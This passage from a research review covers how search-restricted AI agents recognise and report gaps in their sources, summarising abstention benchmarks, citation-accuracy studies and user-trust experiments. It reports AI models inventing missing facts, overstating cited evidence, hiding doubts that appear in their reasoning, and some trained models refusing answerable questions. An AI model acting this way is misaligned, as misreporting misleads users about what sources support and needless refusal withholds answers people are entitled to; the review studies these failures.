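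In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, with and without a search tool, on a mix of answerable questions and similar ones that no search could settle. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the future (who won the 2030 World Cup), some rest on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay) and some are ambiguous (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the American state). Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate of correct abstention on the others from 54.7% to 47.7%.

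Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped by more than half. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search.

The increase in cost was not. Xie and colleagues measure it in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, per correct response:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

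For each question $q$, the model writes $g_q$ tokens, reads $x_q$ tokens and makes $s_q$ searches. The cost weights reflect typical commercial prices, and a response counts as correct if it is either a right answer or an appropriate abstention. Search doubled the average cost from 382 to 765. When the researchers raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy levelled off after about seven, while its abstention rate kept falling and its cost kept rising.

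A first search helped models abstain in DeclineCraft but not here, probably because the two involve different kinds of gaps. A search of the old Minecraft wiki returns a list of horse armor that doesn't include copper, which is a useful clue that the answer is missing. When a question is ambiguous, the retrieved passages may answer one reading of it, making the ambiguity harder to notice.

A restricted agent can still benefit from searching more than once. DeclineCraft's first search found the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so further rounds had little left to find. They would have more to find in an official corpus whose legal terms differ from the public's words. But the agent should separate finding passages from deciding whether they answer the question. It could search several times, discard unhelpful passages, and then have a second model check whether the rest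 are sufficient. This would prevent loosely related text from accumulating, though DeclineCraft did not test it.

### Thinking before answering

DeclineCraft found that, without retrieval, models were worse at spotting gaps when they reasoned at length. Turning thinking on significantly lowered correct abstention for 8 of the 13 models that allow the choice and raised it for none, with an average fall of 14 points. Across all 13, 372 abstentions became premise denials, while the reverse happened only 51 times.

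If premise denials count as abstentions, the effect disappears, and thinking raises the abstention rate by 1.9 points on average. On balance, these models became more likely to say that something unfamiliar did not exist, but not more likely to answer. Counting denials as abstentions also makes newer models look better than older ones, so a benchmark that does this can show progress where a stricter one shows none.

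With one search, the average effect of thinking on correct abstention was close to zero, because abstention rose by 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and fell by 11.6 points in the other seven.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines how training models to reason in this way affects whether they abstain from answering. The benchmark contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions drawn from 20 datasets. The models cannot search, but some questions come with a text to read. In the paper's example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects where such training improves accuracy most.

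The benchmark counts a reply that points out a false assumption as an abstention, so a shift towards such replies cannot explain this result. When the researchers deleted essential information from the mathematics questions, the models often made up the missing details. The models frequently expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can tell internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

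An agent could therefore treat doubts in the model's reasoning as a warning, though some of these warnings would be false. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in their scoring, they detected more uncertainty but also flagged more questions that did have an answer. Their reasoning models date from early 2025, and the mixed results in DeclineCraft, which includes models from 2026, suggest that the effect now varies between model families. An operator should test the agent with its documents attached, both with thinking on and with thinking off.

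### Why near misses are harder

If a user asks a benefits agent about volcanoes, the search returns passages about benefits, and nothing in them looks like an answer. But if the user asks about a new heating grant for tenants, the search may return a page on an older grant for homeowners. That page has an amount, a deadline and a list of conditions, so the model can write a complete and plausible reply if it overlooks that the page is about a different grant. Search engines make this mistake more likely because they rank passages by similarity to the question, and when the answer is missing, a better engine returns passages that resemble it more closely.

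DeclineCraft supports this explanation. Each question opens with a short scenario about familiar parts of the game, such as riding a horse across the plains, which leads the search to retrieve passages about horses. When the researchers removed the scenarios for ten models, correct abstention rose in all ten, from 50.9% to 57.4% on average. Rewriting the query and reranking the search results lowered correct abstention in all 12 models tested, from 54.7% to 49.8% on average. Few of the differences for individual models were statistically significant, but within each experiment they all went in the same direction, which suggests a real effect.

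Xie and colleagues used a judge model to identify, for each unanswerable question, documents that seemed to support an answer and documents that indicated the question had none. The six models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when only supportive documents were present, and 89% to 99% of the time when only documents of the other kind were. The researchers did not assign documents to questions at random, so some of this difference may reflect the questions themselves, but the questions are unlikely to explain a gap this wide on their own.

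Only 13% to 22% of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. Publishers write about what they know, and official sources have the same bias, apart from exceptions such as the US Preventive Services Task Force's statements of insufficient evidence.

An operator could add documents that state what the corpus does not cover. When Xie and colleagues added ten such documents for every question, average abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the new documents ranked too low in the search. Attaching the limits to every passage, for example "applies to England only; fees as of April 2026", may work better, because a retrieved passage that is related to the question but doesn't answer it would then include the warning.

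Restricting the sources improves abstention slightly by itself. The same six models abstained correctly 50.2% of the time when they searched a current copy of Wikipedia and 46.5% of the time when they searched the live web. They did about as well with a low-quality collection of web text (50.1%) as with Wikipedia, but at more than three times the cost. Irrelevant text apparently adds work without making the models more likely to answer. If so, each closely related document added to a whitelist may close some gaps but turn others into near misses.

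### Teaching models to abstain

Joren and colleagues tried to train a small model, Mistral 7B, to abstain. They used 2,000 examples and replaced the right answer with "I don't know" in 400 of them. On Musique, a set of multi-step questions, the untrained model abstained 11.8% of the time and answered wrongly 59.4% of the time. When they made the replacement only where the passages were insufficient, the trained model abstained 2.2% of the time and answered wrongly 74.8% of the time. The training seems mainly to have taught the model to attempt an answer.

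Later methods make models abstain more often. Thakur and colleagues tested two Trust-Align models, which were trained to answer only from retrieved documents and to abstain otherwise. The smaller model abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 49.1% to 22.7%.

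Trust-Align's training was stricter than the benchmark, which accepts answers from memory, but that explains little of the loss. The model abstained on 395 of the 700 answerable questions, and the search had failed to find the source passage for only about 63. In at least 330 cases, the model abstained even though it had been given the relevant passage. When it did answer, it was about as accurate as before. The training made the model more reluctant to answer, but not much better at recognizing whether the answer was missing.

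Another trained model, Abstain-R1, reached 87.7% correct abstention while attempting 73.1% of the answerable questions. Much of the improvement came from its prompt, since the untrained model with the same prompt reached 75.7% correct abstention and attempted 75.9% of the answerable questions.

Prompts also helped in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Telling six models that abstaining was acceptable raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, and showing them examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two percentage points either way. These are useful gains for a few lines of text, but the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

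A separate check can be added to either approach. Joren and colleagues combined the model's confidence with a label for whether the passages were sufficient, and withheld the answers that scored worst. Compared with using confidence alone at the same answer rate, this improved the accuracy of the remaining answers by more than 10 points for one model at low answer rates, but gave the same model no improvement on a harder set of questions. A restricted agent has reason to go further and treat "insufficient" as a veto, since the model's confidence may come from knowledge outside the agent's corpus. Like a confidence threshold, the veto doesn't require changing the model.

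### Do stronger models do better?

None of these experiments includes the strongest current models. Setiawan tested small models, Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024, and DeclineCraft used open models and the cheaper commercial ones, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

Stronger models may have the same faults, since increasing model size has not fixed them so far. Among DeclineCraft's 20 open-weight models, the larger ones answered more accurately but were no better at abstaining. Release date made no significant difference across all 27 models. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that size had almost no effect among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. However, these samples are too small to rule out a modest trend.

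Comparisons between models of similar ability, however, suggest that abstention depends more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is. With thinking off, Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly on 83% of DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions and Qwen3.5 27B on 36%, although Qwen was more accurate on the answerable ones. Developers could probably improve abstention quickly by rewarding it, as OpenAI's results with gpt-5-thinking-mini on short factual questions suggest.

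Greater ability should help models catch some errors more than others. A model that has more knowledge is more likely to detect that a passage names the wrong singer of a well-known song. But no model, however capable, can detect that a regulator changed a fee after its training ended. For the same reason, it can't tell whether an unfamiliar grant is new or imaginary, but it can learn to report that its sources don't mention the grant.

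An operator can test a particular agent by copying DeclineCraft's design. The operator takes a copy of the corpus from six months ago, writes questions from pages that departments have published since, and gives the agent only the old copy. Every question then concerns something real that the agent's sources do not cover, and many will be near misses, because new guidance tends to resemble old guidance. The operator should count premise denials separately from abstentions. The test should also include questions that the old copy does answer, so that an agent cannot score well by declining everything.

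## How should an agent report a gap?

Approved sources often cover only part of a question, so an agent that notices a gap can usually still give a partial answer. An applicant might ask a university's assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score they need and whether an average of 70% is enough. If the documents cover only the first two points, the assistant should answer those and say that the documents don't cover the third, as GOV.UK Chat gives a partial answer when guidance is limited. Most abstention tests score each reply as a whole, so the score doesn't show when a reply gets two parts right and invents the third.

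### A pilot with three-part questions

The pilot in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses five three-part questions about UK immigration, studying abroad and software tools. Each question comes with six different sets of reference material, each covering one, two or all three parts. That makes 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. Mohammadi scored each part separately.

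The partial sets can also easily lead an agent to unsupported conclusions. One set includes the facts that a visa holder pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to the National Health Service as the visa holder, but not what the payment covers. An agent might conclude from this that healthcare is free for the whole family.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times, and a judge model classified the response to each part. For a covered part, the judge chose between a correct answer, an answer with an unsupported claim added, and no answer. For an uncovered part, it decided whether the model had correctly withheld an answer or made an unsupported claim. Hedged claims still counted as unsupported, as in "I don't know, but it usually depends on X." Mohammadi recorded refusals on safety or policy grounds separately.

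When the prompt supplied the material without saying how to use it, Haiku made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama on 90%. Mohammadi added a short instruction to answer only from the material and say when it did not cover part of the question. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. Llama also became slightly too cautious, withholding answers on 7% of the covered parts, up from 1%.

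The table includes the verdicts of a second, stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the same replies.

| Model and prompt | Claims on uncovered parts, Haiku judge | Claims on uncovered parts, Sonnet judge | Claims added to covered parts, Haiku judge | Claims added to covered parts, Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no instruction | 71% | 85% | 25% | 56% |
| Llama, no instruction | 90% | 93% | 26% | 41% |
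| Haiku, instruction | 0% | 2% | 2% | 17% |
| Llama, instruction | 6% | 9% | 8% | 19% |

The pilot is small. One person wrote the cases, the scoring rules and the hand labels used to check the judges, and both judges come from the same company. Without the instruction, Haiku handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama by one judge's scores and 2 points fewer by the other's, so the comparison between the two models is unreliable. But by both judges' scores, the instruction removed nearly all the gap-filling, a drop too large for these weaknesses to explain.

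### Strengthening

With the instruction in place, the models rarely added new facts. Most of the remaining errors made the material sound firmer than it was, which Mohammadi calls strengthening. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and "many job sites prohibit bots" became "no". An applicant whose programme requires 7.0 could act on the first error, and the cited page would seem to confirm it.

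The Sonnet judge found far more of these errors than the Haiku judge. Any judge can detect whether a reply answers a part, but detecting a strengthened claim requires spotting that a word such as "most" is missing. Haiku was probably lenient in general, since Sonnet found more added claims in both models' replies. Haiku may also have been more lenient on its own replies. On the replies without the instruction, switching the judge from Haiku to Sonnet raised Haiku's rate by 31 points and Llama's by 15, although differences in how the two models write could also explain that gap.

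People find the distinction hard as well. Without seeing the judges' verdicts, Mohammadi labelled 30 parts from the replies given under the instruction, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. Rereading showed that three of the disagreements were strengthened answers that Haiku had missed, and three were close paraphrases that Mohammadi had wrongly flagged. A difference of two parts in 30 is too small to show that Sonnet is the better judge, so the true rate could be well above or below 17%. If it is 17% for each covered part, a reply that covers two parts has about a 31% chance of containing at least one such error.

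A faithfulness score, which is the share of a reply's statements that the supplied text supports, is a poor way to monitor how an agent reports gaps. Mohammadi tried a standard one, RAGAS, on 20 replies. None received full marks, not even the five that contained no unsupported claim, because the score counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. A reply with three supported statements and a note that the sources don't cover a fourth point would score 75%, the same as a reply that invents the fourth point. A reply that leaves out the point would score 100%. Tuning an agent to raise this score would therefore teach it to hide gaps.

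Research agents, which read many documents and write long reports, make the same kind of error. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call it smoothing. They took the main conclusions from reports by seven systems and collected the passages for and against each conclusion from the documents the report cited. A judge model then scored how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence. It rated 23% to 32% of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6 as materially overstated, depending on the set of questions, and 85% to 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's "materially overstated" ratings, so the true rates may be lower.

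Some conclusions dropped the conditions under which a result held. Others combined separate findings into a claim that no study had tested. One cause seems to be that the agents read few of the documents they cite. Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from short search extracts that often leave out a source's qualifications.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instruction helped much less. A restricted agent should therefore receive whole sections of guidance, including exceptions, and an instruction to keep words such as "most" and "may".

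### Answer, ask or abstain

Sometimes the sources cover a point but the user has left out a fact that decides it. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. The system finds the right clause, which requires two years' service, and answers yes, but the user has worked there for 14 months. Although the clause is genuine and the reply matches it, the system should have asked about length of service first.

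Baidya therefore gives the agent three choices. It answers if nothing it needs is missing, asks if the user could supply what is missing, and abstains if no reply from the user would help. To measure how incomplete a question is, Baidya compares the number of missing facts with the number of known ones:

$$I(q) = \frac{|V_{\text{missing}}|}{|V_{\text{known}}| + |V_{\text{missing}}|}$$

Baidya proposes that the risk of a false answer rises with $I$, but does not test this statistically, and a count of missing facts seems a poor guide. If the agent knows nine facts about the redundancy case and lacks only the length of service, $I$ is 0.1, yet the missing fact settles the case. The agent would do better to ask whether any missing fact could change the answer.

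Baidya trained a model with 7 billion parameters to decide when to answer, ask or abstain. It identified 58% of the questions that called for abstention, compared with 13% for the best untrained system, and its rate of unsupported answers was 34%, compared with 43% for a basic retrieval system. It was much worse at identifying when to ask. Its accuracy fell from 78% on single questions to 26% in longer conversations, partly because the training setup cut off earlier messages. In a typical near miss, the model was asked for Iceland's GDP, found facts about the country's location and nickname, and chose to answer. The component that writes the answers then made up a figure.

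Baidya concludes that only training can teach a model to make this choice. That seems too strong for abstention, since a short instruction stopped nearly all the gap-filling in Mohammadi's pilot. An operator can use the three choices without special training, and should have the agent choose separately for each part of a question.

When PassiveQA abstains, it also says whether the sources omit the topic altogether or cover the topic but lack the specific fact. If the topic is missing, the user should probably try another organisation, but if only the fact is missing, the same authority may well know the answer. An agent that has checked which kind of silence it faces can give a more specific reason than either of these.

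### What to put in a flag

Suppose the university's assistant finds nothing in its sources on whether a 70% average is enough. A general warning that "some information may be unavailable" leaves the applicant unsure which parts of the reply to trust. The assistant should say which part of the question its sources don't cover, at the point in the reply where the answer would have been.

The agent should then state what it searched and when, for example the university's admissions pages on 5 December. An applicant with a newer prospectus can see that the agent did not have it. The agent should report the result of its search ("I found nothing on this") and not claim that no rule exists.

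The agent should also explain what kind of gap it found, for example that the university will publish new entry requirements in January. It should name whoever can answer the question, here probably the admissions office, and list anything that would change the answer, such as the new requirements or the country where the applicant earned the degree.

An agent that flags a gap should not include a guess at the answer. If it says "I couldn't find this, but 70% is usually enough," it gives the applicant a figure to act on, despite the caveat.

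### Where each claim came from

When the sources cover only part of a question, different sentences in the reply have different grounds, so one citation at the end is not enough. The agent needs provenance for each claim, meaning a record of where the claim came from and what the agent did to it.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement $s$ is attributable to a passage $P$ if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to $P$, $s$". Before applying the test, the checker rewrites the statement so that it makes sense alone. "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the month of the album's release supports that statement, even without stating his age. The checker also needs to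 know when the statement was made, because "died over 15 years ago" is true only from a certain date.

A report fails the test if it makes a stronger claim than its source. For example, "According to the page, the score needed is 6.5" is false if the page reads "most programmes require 6.5". The test does not check whether the page is right or current. Rashkin and colleagues leave that to a separate assessment of the source.

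When an agent flags a gap, such as "the admissions pages do not cover grade averages", its evidence is the search that found nothing, because no passage supports the claim. The agent therefore has to record its searches as well as its sources.

PROV, a provenance model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published as a web standard in 2013, can record both. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a web page, a passage or a sentence in the reply. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as a search or the drafting of a reply. An agent, in PROV's sense, is a person, organisation or piece of software that is responsible for an entity or an activity.

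For the English score, the record would show that the university is responsible for the page and that the drafting step used a passage from it to generate the sentence about 6.5. For the missing grade average, it would show the search terms, the date and the version of the index searched, but no supporting passage. If the university later corrects the page, the operator can find every reply that relied on it.

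Few users would read such a record, but a short label could show them the part that matters most:

- Quoted: the words appear in the source. A program can check this by comparing the text.
- Inferred: the claim follows from one or more passages, as Harrison's age does. The agent should name the passages and the step between them.
- Remembered: the claim comes from the model's training, and no retrieved passage supports it.

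A separate check should apply Rashkin and colleagues' test to every sentence that is not an exact quotation. This is safer than relying on the model to label its own sentences, because it could easily attach a citation to a claim that came from its training. If a claim fails the test, a strictly restricted agent should remove it or correct it to match the passage.

### How often citations support their claims

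Agents that search the open web often fail this test. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined reports with citations from 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A user who clicks on a link will therefore usually find a real page on the right subject, which may reassure them even when the page doesn't support the claim.

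More searching reduced the share of claims that were supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links remained just as relevant.

These figures may be somewhat harsh. If a passage had one citation at the end, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to cover. Many readers would probably read the citation the same way, though.

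Other measurements vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on DRBench, a 2025 benchmark, ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, another benchmark, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tasks and scoring rules differ, so an operator cannot infer a particular agent's error rate from any of these numbers.

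A claim's support may also be somewhere other than its citation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the citation directly after a claim was the most common place to find support, but it supported only 30% to 46% of claims. Other claims were supported by pages cited elsewhere in the reply or by search results that the reply never cited. Some had no support in anything the agent retrieved and may have come from the model's training.

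### How readers respond to expressed doubt

Flagging a gap does little good if people ignore the flag. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered difficult medical questions, most with help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. When some of its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "There is uncertainty, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, but this does not prove that the two wordings differ in effect.

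Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the differences are large.

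Visual signals have a poorer record. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions and an AI's answers, with uncertainty shown for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, for each word or not at all. None of the displays improved accuracy. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Showing uncertainty for each step reduced how often people clicked a link, from 56% of questions to 32%, perhaps because they felt the answer had already been checked. The uncertainty scores came from the model itself, and such scores are often overconfident, so more accurate ones might have helped more.

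Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, also found in an experiment with 4,927 Americans that highlighting the uncertain parts of a reply lowered trust in it, but people spent less time evaluating it. Adding references raised trust by about the same amount whether or not they were valid. A restricted agent will therefore gain trust from citing official pages even when those pages do not support its claims.

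The effects may also be small outside tasks where people have to act on the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a single screenshot of a chatbot's reply. Those who saw a high-confidence signal rated the reply's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, while those who saw a low-confidence signal rated it at 3.62. When participants learned that a reply was wrong, they lost more trust in the chatbot if it had seemed confident.

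In interviews, people also disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and one as a sign that the AI had already checked its work. An agent should therefore give the reason for its doubt ("the page does not list the exceptions") instead of a percentage.

Expressing doubt generally changes what people believe, but it does not reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones. One reason may be that some readers need the warning more than others. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), showing a factuality score for each part of a reply raised trust on average, but lowered it among people who had initially trusted the reply most.

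In all these experiments, the answer came with an expression of doubt, but people could still see and use it. If an agent flags the gap instead of answering, people have no answer to over-rely on, so this may well protect them better than a hedged guess, although none of these studies tested that. Readers could still fill the gap by drawing a tempting conclusion from the parts the agent did answer.

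### A worked reply

Suppose someone moving abroad on a work visa asks whether their wife can work, their children can go to a state school and their wife would pay the lower "home" rate of university fees. The agent's whitelist admits only the visa authority's guidance. In this invented example, the authority's page on family members, updated on 3 November 2026, says that "most partners may take any job" and that school-age children may attend state schools. A second page says that universities decide who pays which fees. Neither page gives the rules for fees.

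A bad reply would be:

> Yes, your wife can take any job and your children can go to a state school. She should also qualify for home fees, as she will be living here legally with full work rights, but it's worth checking with the university. Source: Family members of work visa holders.

The reply omits "most", so it says the wife has a right that she may not have. It also bases its claim about her fee status on her right to work. Nothing in the guidance supports that inference, and the advice to check does not retract the claim. The single citation makes the page appear to support all three answers.

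A better reply would be:

> Your wife can probably work. According to the visa authority's page on family members (updated 3 November 2026), "most partners may take any job", but the page does not list the exceptions. If you tell me which visa you have, I can check whether an exception applies. Your children can go to a state school if they are of school age, according to the same page. I can't tell you which university fees your wife would pay. I searched the visa authority's guidance on 5 December 2026 for "tuition fees", "fee status" and "home student" and found no rules on this, and we can't infer the rate from her right to work. According to the authority's page on university study, each university decides, so you could ask the admissions office where she plans to apply.

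The agent answers the second part, asks about the first and abstains on the third. The last sentence is there because the user might otherwise draw the conclusion given in the bad reply. The search terms could go behind a link if space is short, but the quotation should stay in the text. Several people Warren and colleagues interviewed found it too much effort to open sources, and keeping the quotation in the text lets users see the word "most" without clicking anything.

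## May the agent use other sources or what it learned in training?

In the visa example, the agent declined to say which university fees the wife would pay. A university's website probably gives the answer, and the model may have learned the usual rule in training, but the whitelist excluded both sources. An agent in this position could answer from its training, search a second tier of less authoritative sources, or ask a person, possibly someone at the authority itself.

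### Training a model to use its memory

Developers often train models on a mixture of useful and useless passages so that a poor search does not mislead the models. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Divide-Then-Align* that this training can leave a model unable to decline to answer. Two of the three models they examined never declined a question that neither the passages nor the model's training could answer.

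The researchers sorted questions in two ways. They asked the model each question several times without passages, and counted the answer as known if the model was right often enough. They also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether the retrieved passages contained or implied the answer. On a sample of 100 cases, its judgments matched those of human annotators 93% of the time.

For each of the four combinations, the researchers wrote pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and trained the model to be more likely to give the preferred one. The shares in the table are for Llama-2-7B on the test questions.

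| Passages contain the answer | Model knows it | Share of questions | Preferred reply | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15.5% | The right answer | "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | 7.2% | The right answer, from memory | "I don't know"; wrong answers the model gave after reading the passages |
| Yes | No | 43.6% | The right answer, from the passages | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with or without the passages |
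| No | No | 33.6% | "I don't know" | Wrong answers; the right answer |

When neither source had the answer, the training rejected even the right answer, because rewarding a lucky guess might encourage more guessing.

After this training, the model based on Llama-2-7B abstained on 65% of the questions it could not answer from either its passages or its memory, up from zero. Its overall accuracy, which counts those abstentions as correct, rose from 46.2% to 64.1%. But the share of answerable questions it got right fell from 70.2% to 63.7%, and 38% of its abstentions were on answerable questions. Of the other two models, one lost about three points on answerable questions and the other gained nearly four.

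The results also depended heavily on the share of training examples that called for abstention. At 10%, the model almost never abstained. At 90%, it abstained on about as many unanswerable questions as at 70%, the share used for the main results, but it correctly answered only 43.4% of the answerable ones.

A restricted agent should not use this design, which trains the model to answer from memory whenever the passages lack the answer and it can supply it. Sun and colleagues also trained a version that was meant to answer only when the passages contained the answer. Its overall accuracy was lower, at 58.9%, partly because the scoring penalised it for abstaining on questions it could answer from memory, even though a whitelist requires it to abstain when the passages lack the answer. Two other results are more worrying for an operator. The model still correctly answered 43% of the questions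 that its passages did not cover but it could answer from memory. The published figures also imply that it abstained on more than a quarter of the questions that its passages did answer.

When the passages lacked the answer, the three base models could supply it from memory only 18% to 32% of the time, well below the 55% assumed in the 1,000-question example. These were small models from 2023 and 2024. A current model would have learned more general trivia, but it might not have learned much more about a minor official rule that few pages mention.

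Irrelevant passages also interfere with memory. After training, the models correctly answered only 63% to 77% of the questions that the base models had known without passages. An operator who allows answers from memory should therefore have the agent set the failed passages aside, ask the model the question several times and check that the answers agree.

### Training a model without the facts

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, took the opposite approach and tried to stop models from learning facts. Before training, a program replaced the names of people, places, organisations, products and laws with labels. "Barack Obama was born in" became something like "Person74 was born in", from which a model cannot learn where Obama was born. The program left numbers and dates unchanged and missed 10% to 13% of names. When someone asks the finished model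 a question, the system replaces the names in the question and source passages with labels, then restores the names in the answer.

The researchers trained pairs of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The two models in each pair had the same design and training text, except that the names were replaced in one model's text. For the pair with the most training text, replacing the names lowered accuracy on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, from 27.5% to 1.9% when the models had to answer without the passage. This suggests that the model trained on replaced names had learned very little about named things. When the models were given the passage, replacing the names raised accuracy from 49.8% to 56.7%.

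The advantage held in a test where the models had to find their own evidence and could choose whether to search Wikipedia. On a set of real search questions, the knowledgeless model searched 56% of the time, compared with 41% for the ordinary one. Its rate of unsupported answers was lower, at 13.2% compared with 21.5%, but it still made up some facts despite having almost none to recall.

Cohen and colleagues also report that the knowledgeless models abstained more often. In one test that always supplied search results, they abstained on 19% of those questions instead of 11%. The paper does not break these figures down by whether the search results contained the answer, so some of the increase may reflect a general tendency to abstain.

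The main drawback is that developers have to train the model this way from the start. When the researchers took an ordinary model and continued its training on text without names, its accuracy without passages fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. Training from scratch brought it down to 2.9%. An operator therefore cannot convert a leading model just by training it further, and nobody knows whether the method works for a model that large. Cohen and colleagues add that ordinary models may do better when a search fails entirely, but this hardly matters to a restricted agent, which should abstain in that case anyway.

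A more serious problem is that readers need some background knowledge to use official guidance. If a model treats Glasgow and Scotland as unrelated labels, it cannot connect a page about Scottish rules to someone in Glasgow unless the page states the connection. The system also gives different labels to different names for the same thing, such as "Barack Obama" and "President Obama". It would probably treat HMRC and HM Revenue and Customs as two organisations, so the agent might report that the corpus has no answer when it does.

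It seems better to let the agent use what it learned in training to find and understand passages, but not to support a claim. For example, a model that knows acetaminophen and paracetamol are the same drug can search for the right word, and the answer will still come from the official page. A separate check that the passages support each claim can enforce this rule. If the operator allows some answers from memory, they should concern stable, widely documented facts that do little harm if wrong, such as how many grams are in an ounce. This year's application fee is not stable enough, because it may have changed since training.

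### A second tier of sources

A second tier of sources might include advice charities, professional bodies and reputable newspapers. Unlike what the agent learned in training, these sources have pages the user can check and publishers the user can hold responsible.

In the 1,000-question example, the approved sources cover 700 questions, and the agent answers 97% of them correctly. Suppose a second tier can answer 150 of the other 300 with 85% accuracy. The figures are averages, so some include half an answer.

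| | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tier | 700 | 679 | 21 | 97% |
| Second tier | 150 | 127.5 | 22.5 | 85% |
| Both together | 850 | 806.5 | 43.5 | 94.9% |

The answer rate rises from 70% to 85%, and accuracy falls by only about two percentage points. However, the errors are concentrated in the second tier, which supplies 18% of the answers and just over half of the mistakes. If the reply does not show which tier an answer came from, a reader who has learned to expect 97% accuracy will rely on second-tier answers that are wrong five times as often as expected.

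Labels solve much of this problem because they let people decide which answers to act on according to their own stakes. Suppose a mistake does someone nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, so they should act only on answers that are at least 90% likely to be right. Without labels, they know only that 94.9% of all the answers are right, so they act on every answer and score $806.5 - 9 \times 43.5 = 415$ over the 1,000 questions. With labels, they ignore the second tier and score 490, the same as if the agent had left those answers out. Someone for whom a mistake does only as much harm as a right answer does good can use both tiers and score 763, compared with 658 from the first tier alone.

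These scores leave out any harm from going without an answer. If that harm is more than half as large as the benefit of a right answer, even the cautious person should use the second tier.

The first tier keeps its 97% only if adding a second tier does not change how the agent handles the first. The agent should finish checking the approved sources before it opens the others. Otherwise, a newspaper's summary may replace an official page that the first search missed. The agent should also assess the second tier's passages separately, because repeated searching made models worse at abstaining in the Minecraft experiment.

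The 85% is invented, and a real operator would find it hard to measure because there is no official answer to check against. One way to estimate it is to collect questions that the authority has recently answered and compare those answers with what second-tier sources had published beforehand. The result will probably vary with the kind of question. A medical charity may report the evidence on a treatment as well as a health department does, but if a licensing body has not yet set its fee, no newspaper can know what it will be.

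### Who may authorise leaving the list?

The best-known published rules on instructions are in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI issued a new edition on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the developers' constraints.

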